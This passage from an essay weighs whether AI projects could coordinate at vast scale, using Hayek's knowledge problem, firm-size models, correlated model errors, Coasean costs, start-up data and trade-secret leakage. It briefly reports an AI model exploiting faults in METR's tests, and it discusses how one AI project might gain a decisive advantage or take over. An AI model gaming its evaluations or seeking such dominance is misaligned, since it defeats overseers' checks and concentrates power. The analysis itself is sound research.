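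Patel expects the specialised copies to come from distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Developers already use this to make small models that keep part of a large model's ability. A firm might distil a data-centre operator with deep knowledge of every component. Patel expects such specialists to differ more in skills than in facts, because facts take up little room. He argues that a model with 7 billion weights already knows more than any non-expert about both particle physics and leaky drains, yet has less than 1% of the trillion weights he roughly estimates for human-level intelligence. Making specialists is therefore easier than getting their later experience back into the central model, which runs into the problem of merging again.

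The most speculative mechanism Patel suggests would let copies of a model communicate without words. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, and copies could send these lists to each other directly. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. If the model used 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each to represent that token, the list would take up 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as many. Some of the extra detail might prevent misunderstandings, but the receiving copy would still have to work out which parts mattered.

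Patel raises a similar doubt in a footnote, suggesting that firms may want to keep a narrow channel because it forces the sender to compress information into an insight. *AGIs as collectives* adds that a narrower channel could make a group of AI systems easier for people to understand. The AI teams in the experiments and incidents above communicated in text, which let investigators reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

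### Knowledge of time and place

Even a perfect method of merging would combine only what reaches the centre. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy efficiently. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek replied that no board could have that information.

Hayek granted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But production also depends on what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, such as knowing that a machine is idle, a warehouse has surplus stock or a ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among many people and quickly goes out of date. It is also lost when converted into statistics, because a statistician has to count together things that differ in location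 and quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences.

Hayek's argument depends on change. If nothing changed, a planner could collect the facts slowly and make one plan. Because circumstances change every day, Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions, since he can act on what he knows while it is still true.

That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, though surprisingly little. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less, even if almost none of them know why. Hayek added that a single mind with all the facts would also need something like prices, since it couldn't reconsider every use of every resource whenever something changed.

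A shipper could tell a planner about the half-empty ship if the planner asked in time. Knowledge that people can't put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit, is harder to pass on. Patel's December 2025 essay gives the example of a biologist who says her work involves deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replies that a model could easily learn that. Patel answers that someone would have to train the model on how one particular laboratory prepares its slides, and then train it again for the laboratory's next small task.

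An AI project depends on general knowledge, such as a better training method that a researcher can explain in a paper, and on local knowledge, such as the fact that one rack of chips overheats in the afternoon. AI agents leave written records of much of what they do, so a central AI could obtain far more local knowledge than Hayek's planner, provided it could find the important parts of those records.

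### Which of Hayek's premises does AI weaken?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens two premises behind decentralisation. The first is that people can't pass on their local knowledge. But companies now record sales, movements and conversations in detail, and machine learning can extract some of an expert's tacit skill from records of the expert at work. The second is that no single mind could process all this knowledge. But models can already read up to about a million tokens at once and search much larger stores for the parts they need.

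Their economic model has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café. A manager can work to learn her neighbourhood's tastes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. Headquarters and the managers later bargain over the profits, so a manager puts in more effort if she would still have a café to run when bargaining fails. This is a reason to let her own the café. But if headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which makes her effort more valuable.

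Let $G$ be the value of a little extra effort when all three cooperate, and $v$ its value when only the manager and headquarters cooperate, using her café alone. Coordinating the two cafés multiplies $v$ by $\lambda$, and without headquarters she could achieve a fraction $\alpha$ of $v$. Under the model's bargaining rule, her own reward for the extra effort is

$$\text{centralised: } \frac{G}{3} + \frac{\lambda v}{6}, \qquad \text{decentralised: } \frac{G}{3} + \frac{v}{6} + \frac{\alpha v}{2}$$

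The centralised reward is larger if $\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns both cafés, so central ownership is better under this condition and may be better even without it. If a manager working alone could achieve a fifth of $v$, coordination would have to make her effort more than 60% more valuable to meet the condition.

If only a café's manager can have the local knowledge needed to run it, headquarters gains nothing from owning the café, and the manager should own it. This matches Hayek's conclusion. If AI can transfer that knowledge to headquarters, the condition above applies again.

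Limited attention makes it harder to meet. With $N$ cafés, of which headquarters can follow only $K$, the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 100 cafés and $\alpha$ still at 0.2, if headquarters can follow only ten cafés, central control is worthwhile only when $\lambda$ is above 12, which is implausible. The threshold falls to 2.4 if headquarters can follow 50 cafés and to 1.2 if it can follow all 100. An AI system that let headquarters follow all 100 cafés instead of ten could make central control worthwhile even if nothing else changed.

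The model's main reason for local ownership applies to people. It largely disappears in an AI-run project, because an AI manager successfully trained to serve the firm doesn't need to own a café to fall back on. It is still uncertain whether knowledge can be sent to the centre and whether anything there can process it. The equations don't settle either question, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built assumptions about both into the model.

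Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss reasons to keep some decisions local even with AI. People are still better at some physical tasks and at reading faces and voices. AI systems do worse on rare cases, for which they have little data, and customers' more unusual tastes are hard to predict. Distance matters when a decision can't wait for a reply, as with a spacecraft on Mars. No contract between AI systems can cover every situation, so some systems may need freedom to act when something unforeseen happens. Laws may also require a person to decide, and many people want a human judge or therapist even if a machine does the job well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these reasons to become less important, leading to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

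Their best examples of central control come from shops. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields, a chain of biscuit shops, used software to tell each branch when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Computers could evidently replace a good deal of local judgement long before modern AI. But each branch of Mrs. Fields did much the same thing, and headquarters could track its performance by counting the biscuits it sold. A research project has fewer repeated decisions and no similar daily measure of progress.

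### A hundred billion tokens a day

Suppose a project runs a million AI agents and each writes 100,000 tokens a day, which makes 100 billion tokens. An AI director that can read a million tokens at a time would need 100,000 readings to cover one day's output. At a minute per reading, that would take about 69 days. To fit everything into a single reading, the project would have to summarise each agent's daily output in one token, which is often only part of a word.

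Patel proposes running more copies of the director. Each of 100,000 copies could read everything that ten AI agents wrote and summarise it in 1,000 tokens. Another hundred copies would each read a thousand summaries and write a report of 10,000 tokens, and the director would read all hundred reports at once. This could take a few minutes, and information would take only three steps to get from the front line to the top, compared with six in a human firm with a million front-line workers and ten people under each manager.

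Parallel reading works very well for questions that can be split into parts and checked separately. To find out whether anyone has seen a particular error message, the director can have every copy check its own million tokens and report back. The copies can also read each AI agent's work in full, which no large human firm can afford to do for its employees. But the director itself still receives an average of one token per AI agent, and a copy that has read everything about ten AI agents knows almost nothing about the other 999,990.

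A central AI could miss facts that matter only in combination. Suppose one AI agent notes that a training dataset contains the same month twice, and another agent elsewhere notes a result that is slightly too good. Together, the two notes would reveal an expensive mistake. But if the project assigns agents to readers at random, the chance that the same reader sees both notes is about 1 in 110,000, and neither note looks important enough to include in a short summary.

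The project can make connections more likely to be noticed by giving related work to the same reader, much as human firms create departments. This helps with connections somebody expected. A searchable store of notes helps with unexpected ones, since a copy puzzled by the good result could search for known faults in the data, though only if it is puzzled enough to do so.

Merging through the weights would avoid the limit on reading, since training can take in far more text than a context can hold. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times the project's daily output. However, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite evidence that models struggle with facts that rarely appear in their training data. A local fact such as the repeated month might appear only once, so daily training could teach mega-Sundar how the project usually works but miss what went wrong on a particular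 day.

A director could also manage without most of the facts, which Hayek said even a single mind would have to do. If a power failure shut down a tenth of the project's computers, the director could raise an internal price for computing time until demand fell by a tenth. Each AI agent would compare the price with the value of its own experiment, and the less valuable experiments would wait. Agents that shared the project's goals would have no reason to exaggerate the value of their experiments. But an agent can't easily put a value on an experiment that might show the whole programme to be mistaken.

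A central AI could therefore run a much larger organisation than a human chief executive can, but probably by leaving most decisions to copies of itself that are closer to the work. It could find out almost anything it thought to ask about, but it would be weakest on issues that nobody had realised they should ask about.

### Tests from outside

A director with all the facts could still use them to pursue the wrong target. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern Branwen accepts that computers can now solve planning problems far beyond the reach of Soviet planners, and that technology companies routinely plan with millions of variables. But he worries that a plan is only as good as the measure it is designed to improve. For example, a company can increase its daily users for years without ever making money.

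Bankruptcy eventually exposes such mistakes but reveals very little about their causes. Branwen describes a business that makes billions of decisions and learns only whether it has gone bankrupt, which is one bit of information about all of them combined. Planning inside the firm allows much faster learning but can go wrong without anyone noticing, so he argues that it needs a slower test from outside.

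He illustrates this with DeepMind's work on AI players of a team game, capture the flag. The goal was to win, but it is hard to tell from a win which of thousands of moves helped. Each player therefore learned mostly from points during the match, which came often but could mislead, because a player might collect points while its team lost. To correct for this, a second process compared the 30 players' results after each set of matches and replaced the worse players with altered versions of the better ones. It also adjusted how much different kinds of points counted for each player.

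Patel agrees that firms will need an outside test and expects markets to keep providing it. He suggests that a director inside the firm might give more money and computing to the best-performing departments. This gives more than one bit of feedback, but a department's profit depends on the prices it pays and receives. If it trades mainly with other departments, headquarters has in effect chosen those prices, so the test is no longer independent. Hayek noted that even a large factory relies on outside suppliers for its roof tiles and stationery. An AI firm that replaced all its suppliers would lose the outside prices that could show it was wasting resources. This is a bigger problem for Dai's economy under one AGI than for a very large company that still has competitors.

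AI research has some quicker tests, such as running a program or checking a mathematical proof, but many useful results are harder to check. When a project writes its own tests, its AI agents may learn to exploit faults in those tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with METR's. Customers and rival laboratories check results more independently, but more slowly.

Branwen also asks why the best companies don't take over every industry by reproducing themselves. He answers that a company consists of people, so a new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. Patel thinks AI firms could escape this limit by copying their best departments exactly. They would then improve faster through selection, but each round of copying would leave them with less variety.

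### Copies with the same blind spots

Variety matters because, as with the two signatures on a payment, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the director asks $N$ copies to forecast the result of an experiment and averages their answers. If every copy's errors are equally large on average, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two, the average is as accurate as that of

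$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent forecasters. A million copies are also worth about five, because the number can never exceed $1/\rho$.

Hadfield and Koh warn of such shared mistakes but don't measure the correlation. They point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when about $1 trillion of share value disappeared within 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. This is weak evidence about shared blind spots. In the study they cite, automated traders couldn't absorb the selling because they had a limited capacity to bear risk, and programs that reasoned quite differently could have the same limit.

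Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) made a well-known case for variety among problem solvers. In their simulation, each solver looks for high values among points on a circle by trying three step lengths in turn and moving whenever it finds a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the last got stuck, so ten identical solvers would do no better than one. Ten solvers picked at random did better than the ten best individuals, by about two points on a scale of 100, because the best solvers had similar step lengths and got stuck in similar places.

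The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem published with the simulation is close to trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that a diverse group always contains someone who can improve on a wrong answer, while copies of the best solver sometimes get stuck. She also thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues later found that the simulation's result depends on the problem. Hong and Page gave the points random values, so a solver that did well on one circle had little advantage on the next. When neighbouring points had similar values, skill carried over from one problem to another, and groups of the best solvers often won.

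Skill in AI research presumably does carry over, so a project shouldn't replace its best model with a random selection of weaker ones. AI copies are also less rigid than the solvers in the simulation, because their output varies by chance and a project can give them different instructions and evidence. This variation would help the copies explore more ideas, but it might not correct a false belief they all learned in training.

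A different model is a better checker only if it doesn't make too many mistakes of its own. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which people or AI systems check a decision one after another. The checker with the highest ratio between its chance of correcting an error and its chance of introducing one should go last. Suppose a project's best model corrects 60% of errors in other systems' work and spoils 2% of correct decisions, a ratio of 30. When it checks a copy's work, it might correct only 10% of errors, which lowers the ratio to 5. A weaker but different model that corrects 30% and spoils 3% has a ratio of 10, so it should check last. If the weaker model spoils 8%, its ratio falls below 4, and the copy should check last instead.

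## Would cheaper coordination make firms larger or smaller?

Even if an AI system could run a very large organisation, such an organisation may never form, because smaller rivals might do the same work more cheaply. Coase argued that a firm stops growing when organising another job internally costs as much as buying it from outside. AI could lower the cost of organising work inside a firm, which would favour larger firms, but it could also lower the cost of dealing with other firms, which would favour smaller ones.

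### Skill and coordination

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a model of firms whose workers can be people, copies of an AI model or a mixture. Competence, in their terms, is how good the workers are at tasks such as coding. Coordination is how well they work with each other. It covers both communication and conflicting goals, so it combines the problems that Shah wanted Dai to keep apart. In a firm with $m$ workers and total output $F$, output per worker is

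$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{\varphi m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{y} \times \frac{1}{1+m}$$

where $L$ is competence and $y$ is the workers' average coordination. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off, and the constant $\varphi$ sets how large it can become. The term with $y$ is what workers gain by building on what their colleagues have done. The final fraction is what they lose because each has to spread attention over more colleagues. These two terms combine into $(1+m)^{y-1}$, which falls as the firm grows whenever $y$ is below 1.

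An extra worker therefore raises everyone's output while the firm is small and lowers it once the gains from dividing the work have levelled off. Output per worker is highest at

$$m^* = \frac{\varphi}{1-y} - 1$$

Imas and colleagues set $\varphi$ at 1.75 and begin with coders whose coordination is 0.75. A coder working alone produces 3.6 units, while six in one firm produce 5.0 each. Output per coder falls to 4.8 in a firm of twelve, so twelve coders would end up in two competing firms of six. The table applies the same formulas to coders who coordinate better but are equally competent.

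| Coordination $y$ | Best size | Output per worker, compared with $y = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 2.0 |
| 1 or more | none | rises with size |

Between 0.97 and 0.99, the best firm triples in size, but each worker produces only about 9% more. So firms could become much larger without becoming much more efficient, and a large AI firm would not necessarily be far ahead of smaller ones.

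Better skills, by contrast, don't change which firm size is best, because they multiply output by the same factor in a firm of five and a firm of five thousand. When Imas and colleagues let coders team up with writers, output per worker rose from 5.0 to 13.8, but the best firm still had six people. They also raised the skills of AI copies from average to superhuman, and the best AI firm still had about seven copies.

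In a large firm, total output grows roughly as $m^y$, so $y$ is the scaling exponent in Ord's estimates for teams of AI agents. Imas and colleagues give his range as 0.48 to 0.68, which implies a best size of about two to four copies in their formula. But the range leaves out the benefit of finishing sooner, and total output keeps rising beyond the best size, so a project with a deadline could still have good reason to run a hundred copies.

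### How far to trust the sizes

Imas and colleagues call their formula "a little 'ad hoc'", and the value of $\varphi$ is only illustrative. Doubling $\varphi$ would slightly more than double every best size. The formula also fits existing firms badly. Walmart has about 2.1 million workers, and for that to be the best size, $y$ would have to be about 0.999999. That seems implausible, because people lose information whenever they hand over work.

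One reason for the mismatch is that each firm in the model is a single team, whereas a real company could employ all twelve coders in two separate teams of six and lose nothing. The model's optimal size is therefore a better guide to how many workers should depend closely on each other than to how many one owner should employ. An AI project could run thousands of four-copy teams, much as a retail chain runs thousands of shops.

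A firm's best size also depends on the type of competition it faces. Williamson's assumptions gave an exponent of about 0.954. With that exponent, the formula from Imas and colleagues gives a best size of 37, while the most profitable firm in the earlier example had about 39,000 front-line workers. The results differ largely because new firms can enter freely in the newer model, so a firm survives only if it produces as cheaply as any other. In Williamson's model the price stays fixed, so a less efficient firm can survive. An AI laboratory with an AI model that nobody else can match is closer to Williamson's firm, and it could profitably grow well past its most efficient size until rivals caught up.

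### Could one firm take the whole market?

If $y$ is above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Imas and colleagues call AI systems with $y$ above 1 "supercooperative". They prove that as a market becomes very large, a single AI firm comes to produce almost everything if $y$ is above 1, while every firm's share shrinks towards zero if $y$ is below 1.

When $y$ is just above 1, larger firms have only a slight advantage. At $y = 1.1$, a firm would have to be about a thousand times as large as a rival for each of its workers to produce twice as much. In large firms, the cost of producing $Q$ units grows as $Q^{1/y}$, so two equal firms splitting a market would together spend about 6.5% more than a single firm supplying all of it. At $y = 1.01$, they would spend only 0.7% more, and a competitor with cheaper electricity or a slightly better model could easily make up that difference.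 The sudden change that Imas and colleagues describe occurs only as the market becomes infinitely large, and they say their calculations don't establish that a jump would occur in a finite market.

Limited demand can also keep a firm small. In one example, buyers want at most 200 units, even for free. If each AI copy had a competence of 5 and a coordination of exactly 1, nine copies could supply them all. If competence doubled, five copies would be enough. Firms could therefore grow as coordination improved and later shrink as fewer copies could meet all the demand.

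Demand would probably limit an AI project less than it limits other businesses. A project that uses its copies to build better AI uses their research itself, and it can use much more research than customer service. It would more likely run short of money or chips. In the model, a firm can rent any number of copies at the same price, but a real project that wanted a large share of the world's chips would drive up their price.

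Imas and colleagues write that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would likely prevent what they call a "firm singularity". They say repeatedly that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

The human share of the workforce matters near the threshold because the best size depends on average coordination. Suppose AI copies have a coordination of 0.99 and people 0.75. The best size is then 174 for a firm of copies alone, but about 50 if one worker in ten is a person. If the copies improve to 1.02, the AI-only firm crosses the threshold, while the mixed firm stays just below it with an average of 0.993. The mixed firm then has an incentive to replace its people, because doing so raises its average and lets it grow further. Imas and colleagues found that this feedback speeds up growth when AI coordinates better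 than people, but that replacing people slows growth when people coordinate better.

People could make up far less than a tenth of the workforce in a human-run project. With 5,000 staff and a million AI copies, they would make up about 0.5% and hardly affect the average. But this calculation counts each person as one worker among many, so it understates the effect of a person whose approval everyone else is waiting for.

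AI firms could replace human ones without becoming very large. In another example, Imas and colleagues assume that people won't work for less than it costs to run a copy, and then gradually improve the copies' coordination. AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones when $y$ is about 0.85, and all twelve human specialists lose their jobs at once. The best AI firm at that point has about eleven copies.

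### Cheaper dealing between firms

AI might also make it easier to buy from other firms. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to reduce market friction by researching products and comparing prices for their owners. According to Imas and colleagues, Shahidi and others (2025) considered whether AI agents could remove the costs of searching and contracting, a possibility they called a "Coasean singularity". If those costs fell to almost nothing, the main reason Coase gave for firms to exist would disappear.

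Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, describe what might replace them. A customer would tell a personalised AI interface what she wanted. A thin layer of shared rules would turn this request into instructions, and many small, specialised AI agents would compete to carry them out. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

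Klein and Wieczorek start from the cost of connecting suppliers. If 200 software services all have to work together and each pair needs its own connection, there are 19,900 connections to maintain. If every service instead connects to one shared standard, 200 are enough. Companies have tried to split up their software this way before. They were disappointed, Klein and Wieczorek explain, because services changed their formats, failures spread from one to another, and two services could use the same label for different things. One might use "delivery date" for the day a parcel leaves the warehouse, and another for the day it arrives. Klein and Wieczorek think language models can sort out many such misunderstandings without a programmer writing a translation for each one.

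They add that knowledge in fields such as medicine, law and software now goes out of date quickly. A company with its own tax department has to keep up with every rule change just for itself, whereas an outside specialist can spread that work over hundreds of clients. The case for buying from the specialist therefore gets stronger as the rules change faster.

Checking the results could undo these savings. Klein and Wieczorek say that their arrangement is stable only if the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. That condition is plausible when a buyer can test each part separately with an existing test. But when the parts also have to fit together, a job with 20 suppliers has 190 pairs that might clash, and Brooks's problem returns. Small suppliers of translation and payment services could therefore do well, while an aircraft engine or a new AI model would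 still be hard to buy in pieces.

Klein and Wieczorek also expect some industries to become more concentrated. Regulation and expensive equipment favour large firms, as do networks that become more useful with each new member. They say a few firms could come to dominate businesses such as developing large AI models and renting out computing, because training a model has large economies of scale. Even if they are right about most of the economy, AI projects could grow while the firms that buy from them shrink.

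Markets of AI agents could also create problems. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which people send AI "clones" to find partners for them. The clones can search an unlimited population, but they represent their owners imperfectly. When a good match depends on enough different qualities, a person does better by meeting just two candidates herself than by relying on a clone. A firm that can't fully describe what it needs may have the same problem with an AI agent that buys on its behalf.

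Bargaining is another difficulty. An owner gains by sending a patient negotiator, and with AI she can choose the negotiator's preferences almost freely. Hadfield and Koh warn that if both sides do this, they may destroy some of the value they are bargaining over. Hadfield and Koh also report experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. A buyer who faced such prices would have more reason to do the work in-house.

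But AI might also let separate firms trust each other more, because two programs may be able to read each other's code before they act. Human negotiators can't inspect each other's intentions this way. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that reading each other's code can make cooperation stable when each side would otherwise gain by cheating. For example, each firm could submit a program that cooperates only if the other firm's program is identical to it. A firm that altered its program to cheat would then lose the other's cooperation. This is harder with current AI models, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by reading its weights.

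### Which cost falls faster?

Coase's reasoning implies that firms could grow or shrink, depending on whether the cost of organising work internally or the cost of arranging to buy it from outside falls further. Suppose buying any job from outside costs a firm £100 in search, negotiation and checking, on top of the price of the work. Organising the first job internally costs £1, the second £2, and so on. The firm does 100 jobs itself, because organising the 101st would cost £101, while arranging to buy it would cost £100.

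| Effect of AI | Cost of buying a job | Cost of organising the $n$th job | Jobs done internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | £100 | £1 × $n$ | 100 |
| Both costs fall by half | £50 | £0.50 × $n$ | 100 |
| Buying falls by 90%, organising by half | £10 | £0.50 × $n$ | 20 |
| Buying falls by half, organising by 90% | £50 | £0.10 × $n$ | 500 |

Coordination becomes cheaper in every case except the first, yet the firm can stay the same size, shrink to a fifth of its size or become five times as large. The size of the change also depends on how steeply internal costs rise with the number of jobs. If they rose with its square root, halving them while the cost of buying stayed the same would quadruple the firm instead of doubling it. The evidence on human firms suggested that internal costs rise slowly, so even a small difference between the savings on internal coordination and on buying could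 change the firm's size a lot.

In AI research, the cost of coordinating inside a firm seems likely to fall faster than the cost of buying from outside. Copies of an AI in one project can share files and context freely if training has given them the right goals. AI agents from different companies have owners who want different prices, and a laboratory that asked an outside supplier to improve its training method would first have to reveal the method. For routine work that anyone can check, such as translation or bookkeeping, the cost of buying could easily fall faster. A laboratory might therefore buy more of its ordinary services while doing even more of its research itself.

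### Start-ups with fewer people

Early data on new companies show teams getting smaller. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, used employee records to compare start-ups built around AI with non-AI start-ups of the same age in the same industry. Their sample included companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator and other American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* counts nearly 2,900 Y Combinator companies and tens of thousands of others in the sample.

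The AI-native companies had 25% fewer employees. Engineers made up a larger share of their staff, while the shares of managers and of entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Investors valued the two groups about equally, so AI-native companies were worth more per employee. Kim and Koning think a main reason is that these companies build AI into their products, in addition to using AI tools for existing work. A company that sells automated legal advice, for example, can serve more clients without hiring more lawyers.

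These figures count only people. If a conventional start-up has 40 employees and an AI-native one has 30 employees and 20 full-time AI agents, the AI-native company is 25% smaller by headcount but 25% larger if the agents are counted as workers. Imas and colleagues argue that researchers should count the computing power a firm rents for AI agents as part of its size, and track its spending on AI alongside its payroll. Until researchers do this, the data can't show whether AI-native firms coordinate fewer workers once AI agents are included.

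The comparison also can't show that AI caused the difference, because founders who choose to build AI products may prefer small teams anyway. Equal valuations are weak evidence of equal output, since investors may have been paying for expected growth in a fashionable field.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, come closer to isolating the effect of AI. They compared start-ups whose work AI could largely do with less exposed start-ups, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The study covers nearly 95,000 American companies founded between 2018 and 2021, according to *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, a summary from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where three of the researchers work. After the release, the more exposed start-ups reduced employment by about 8%, mostly among junior staff, and became more productive. In the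 more exposed industries, the number of active start-ups rose by about 7%, and total employment did not change.

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2025), in *Prompted to Start*, also found that more people were starting companies, with 20% more start-ups founded in industries more exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones. Together, the studies suggest that AI has so far made young firms more numerous and smaller.

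This is what Klein and Wieczorek predict, but it also fits the model from Imas and colleagues, in which AI that is skilled but coordinates poorly can make firms smaller. They cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and others (2025) in which individuals with AI matched the quality of two-person human teams. A founder who no longer needs a second person for a job has a smaller firm even if buying from other firms is no easier than before. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether start-ups also buy more from other firms. Either way, a start-up with thirty employees provides little evidence about a laboratory that can run a million copies of an AI.

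### A profit nobody has taken

One objection from a 2019 debate is that if coordination improved enough to make size a decisive advantage, investors should notice this too and act on it before any single project could outgrow the rest of the world.

The debate concerned a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy as the Industrial Revolution did but 10 to 100 times faster, and many projects share in the progress. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that even then one project could get far enough ahead to take over the world. It could use whatever others published or sold while keeping its own discoveries secret, and its lead would grow for as long as it could afford to buy what it needed.

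Paul Christiano, often cited for the opposite view, replied in the comments that progress depends heavily on chips, energy and data. A project has to buy these from the rest of the economy, and projects that sell their technology can afford more of them than a project that hoards it. To have more computing power than everyone else together, a project would need a large fraction of the world's spending, and by then it would be more like a coalition of states. A project might instead have only a small fraction of the world's computing power but more than any single rival. Christiano argued that if economies of scale were important enough for such a project to win, the market must be failing on a gigantic scale.

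If output grew as the number of workers to the power 1.5, ten equal laboratories would produce about 3.2 times as much merged as they do separately, with the same people and chips. Anyone who bought all ten and merged them could make a large profit. If nobody tries, the most likely explanation is that the advantage of size is much smaller. With an exponent of 1.1, the merger would add only about 26%. With Ord's exponents, turning the ten laboratories into one big team would reduce their output.

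Christiano didn't think such a market failure was impossible, but he wanted an explanation for it. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that his argument required one. He pointed out that AI companies could run for years on investors' money, as DeepMind was then doing. Wei Dai doubted that this could last in a very fast-growing economy, where even Google might be unable to pay for a competitive research programme without profiting from it. But he noted that a company could earn money and keep its lead by selling AI services without revealing how they worked, as Google does with its search engine.

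Governments are a possible exception to Christiano's objection, because they can raise money without selling anything. Kokotajlo imagined a government that taxed a booming AI economy and spent the revenue on a secret project. The project could use everything discovered in the public economy as well as its own results, and it wouldn't fall behind for lack of customers. Christiano had already agreed that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead of the others technologically.

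Kokotajlo later changed his mind about much of the original argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called one of its key steps "importantly flawed". He still thought a decisive lead was possible in a soft takeoff, but he had come to believe that the more widely progress is distributed, the less likely any one project is to gain such a lead.

The model from Imas and colleagues suggests another way the profit could go unclaimed, at least for a while. They point out that an improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark could reorganise an economy that is close to the tipping point. Investors can't act on an advantage that nobody has measured, and a laboratory might discover it first in its own unreleased models. Competition law could also prevent a merger that everyone involved knew would be profitable, and the founders of rival laboratories might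 refuse to work for each other.

These delays would matter most if coordination improved suddenly. If it improved over several years, rivals with similar models would notice the same gains, and the price of chips would rise as they all tried to expand. Christiano's objection is therefore strong against the idea that a small project could quietly outgrow the rest of the world. It is much weaker when applied to a company or government that already controls a large share of the world's chips, which could benefit from its size without first buying out its rivals.

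## Would an AI project keep its secrets better than a human firm?

A laboratory with more chips than its rivals gains little from a discovery if those rivals learn of it a month later. Bostrom expected an AI-run project to keep its discoveries secret for longer because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. How much that would help depends on how secrets leak from organisations.

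### How secrets leave human firms

An engineer who moves to a competitor takes what she remembers, and sometimes a copy of her files. Competitors can also bribe current employees, talk to shared suppliers, or buy the product and take it apart.

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly this happens (*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, 1985). Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development.

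These figures are probably less precise than they look. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021) asked firms in Flanders similar questions in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*. In trial interviews, managers could easily say whether a decision had leaked but struggled to say, even roughly, how long it had taken. Firms whose decisions had leaked were also more likely to face imitators.

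Using a discovery takes longer than hearing about it. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, found that the most common delay before one firm cited another's scientific papers was 3.3 years, and the same method gave 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after someone has built on the earlier work and published the result, so these delays are consistent with Mansfield's much shorter ones.

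Court records give some idea of who takes trade secrets. For *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts*, Almeling, Snyder and colleagues (2010) read 394 American decisions: 273 from a random sample covering 1950 to 2007, and all 121 they could find from 2008. The accused was a current or former employee, or had help from one, in 52% of the older cases and 59% of the newer ones. Business partners such as suppliers and customers were involved in 40% and 31%, and unrelated outsiders in only 3% and 9%. A companion study of state courts, summarised by the law firm Littler, found that employees or business partners were involved in 93% of cases.

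Almeling and colleagues go too far in suggesting that fears of unknown spies may be overblown, because a company can sue only if it notices a theft and can name a suspect. It will usually know where a former employee now works, but it may never learn that a foreign intelligence service has read its email. The researchers acknowledge that most thefts never lead to a written court decision. Their study is good evidence that insiders and partners take many secrets, but it does little to show that outsiders take few.

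Suppliers can leak a firm's secrets because they often need to know how a product works before they can make a part for it. *Vertical Integration, Secrecy, and High-Tech Industries* (Barrera and Waldman, 2019) describes a lawsuit over the Jeep's front grille, which DaimlerChrysler had hired AM General to design and make. AM General later worked on the Hummer for General Motors, and DaimlerChrysler accused AM General of passing on the Jeep design. In the paper's economic model, a firm sometimes makes a part itself, even at a higher cost, to avoid this risk.

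Employees also give information away deliberately, and their employers may benefit. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 technical managers in the American steel industry. Within a year, 83% had given technical information to colleagues at other steel firms. In one case, a manager who couldn't get a new casting machine to work phoned a friend at a direct competitor, who told him how to fix it. He then owed the friend a favour. Schrader found that managers mostly traded in ways that suited their firms, and that firms whose staff took part tended to perform better. A firm that stopped all such conversations would keep more secrets but learn less from other firms.

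### Leaks from today's AI projects

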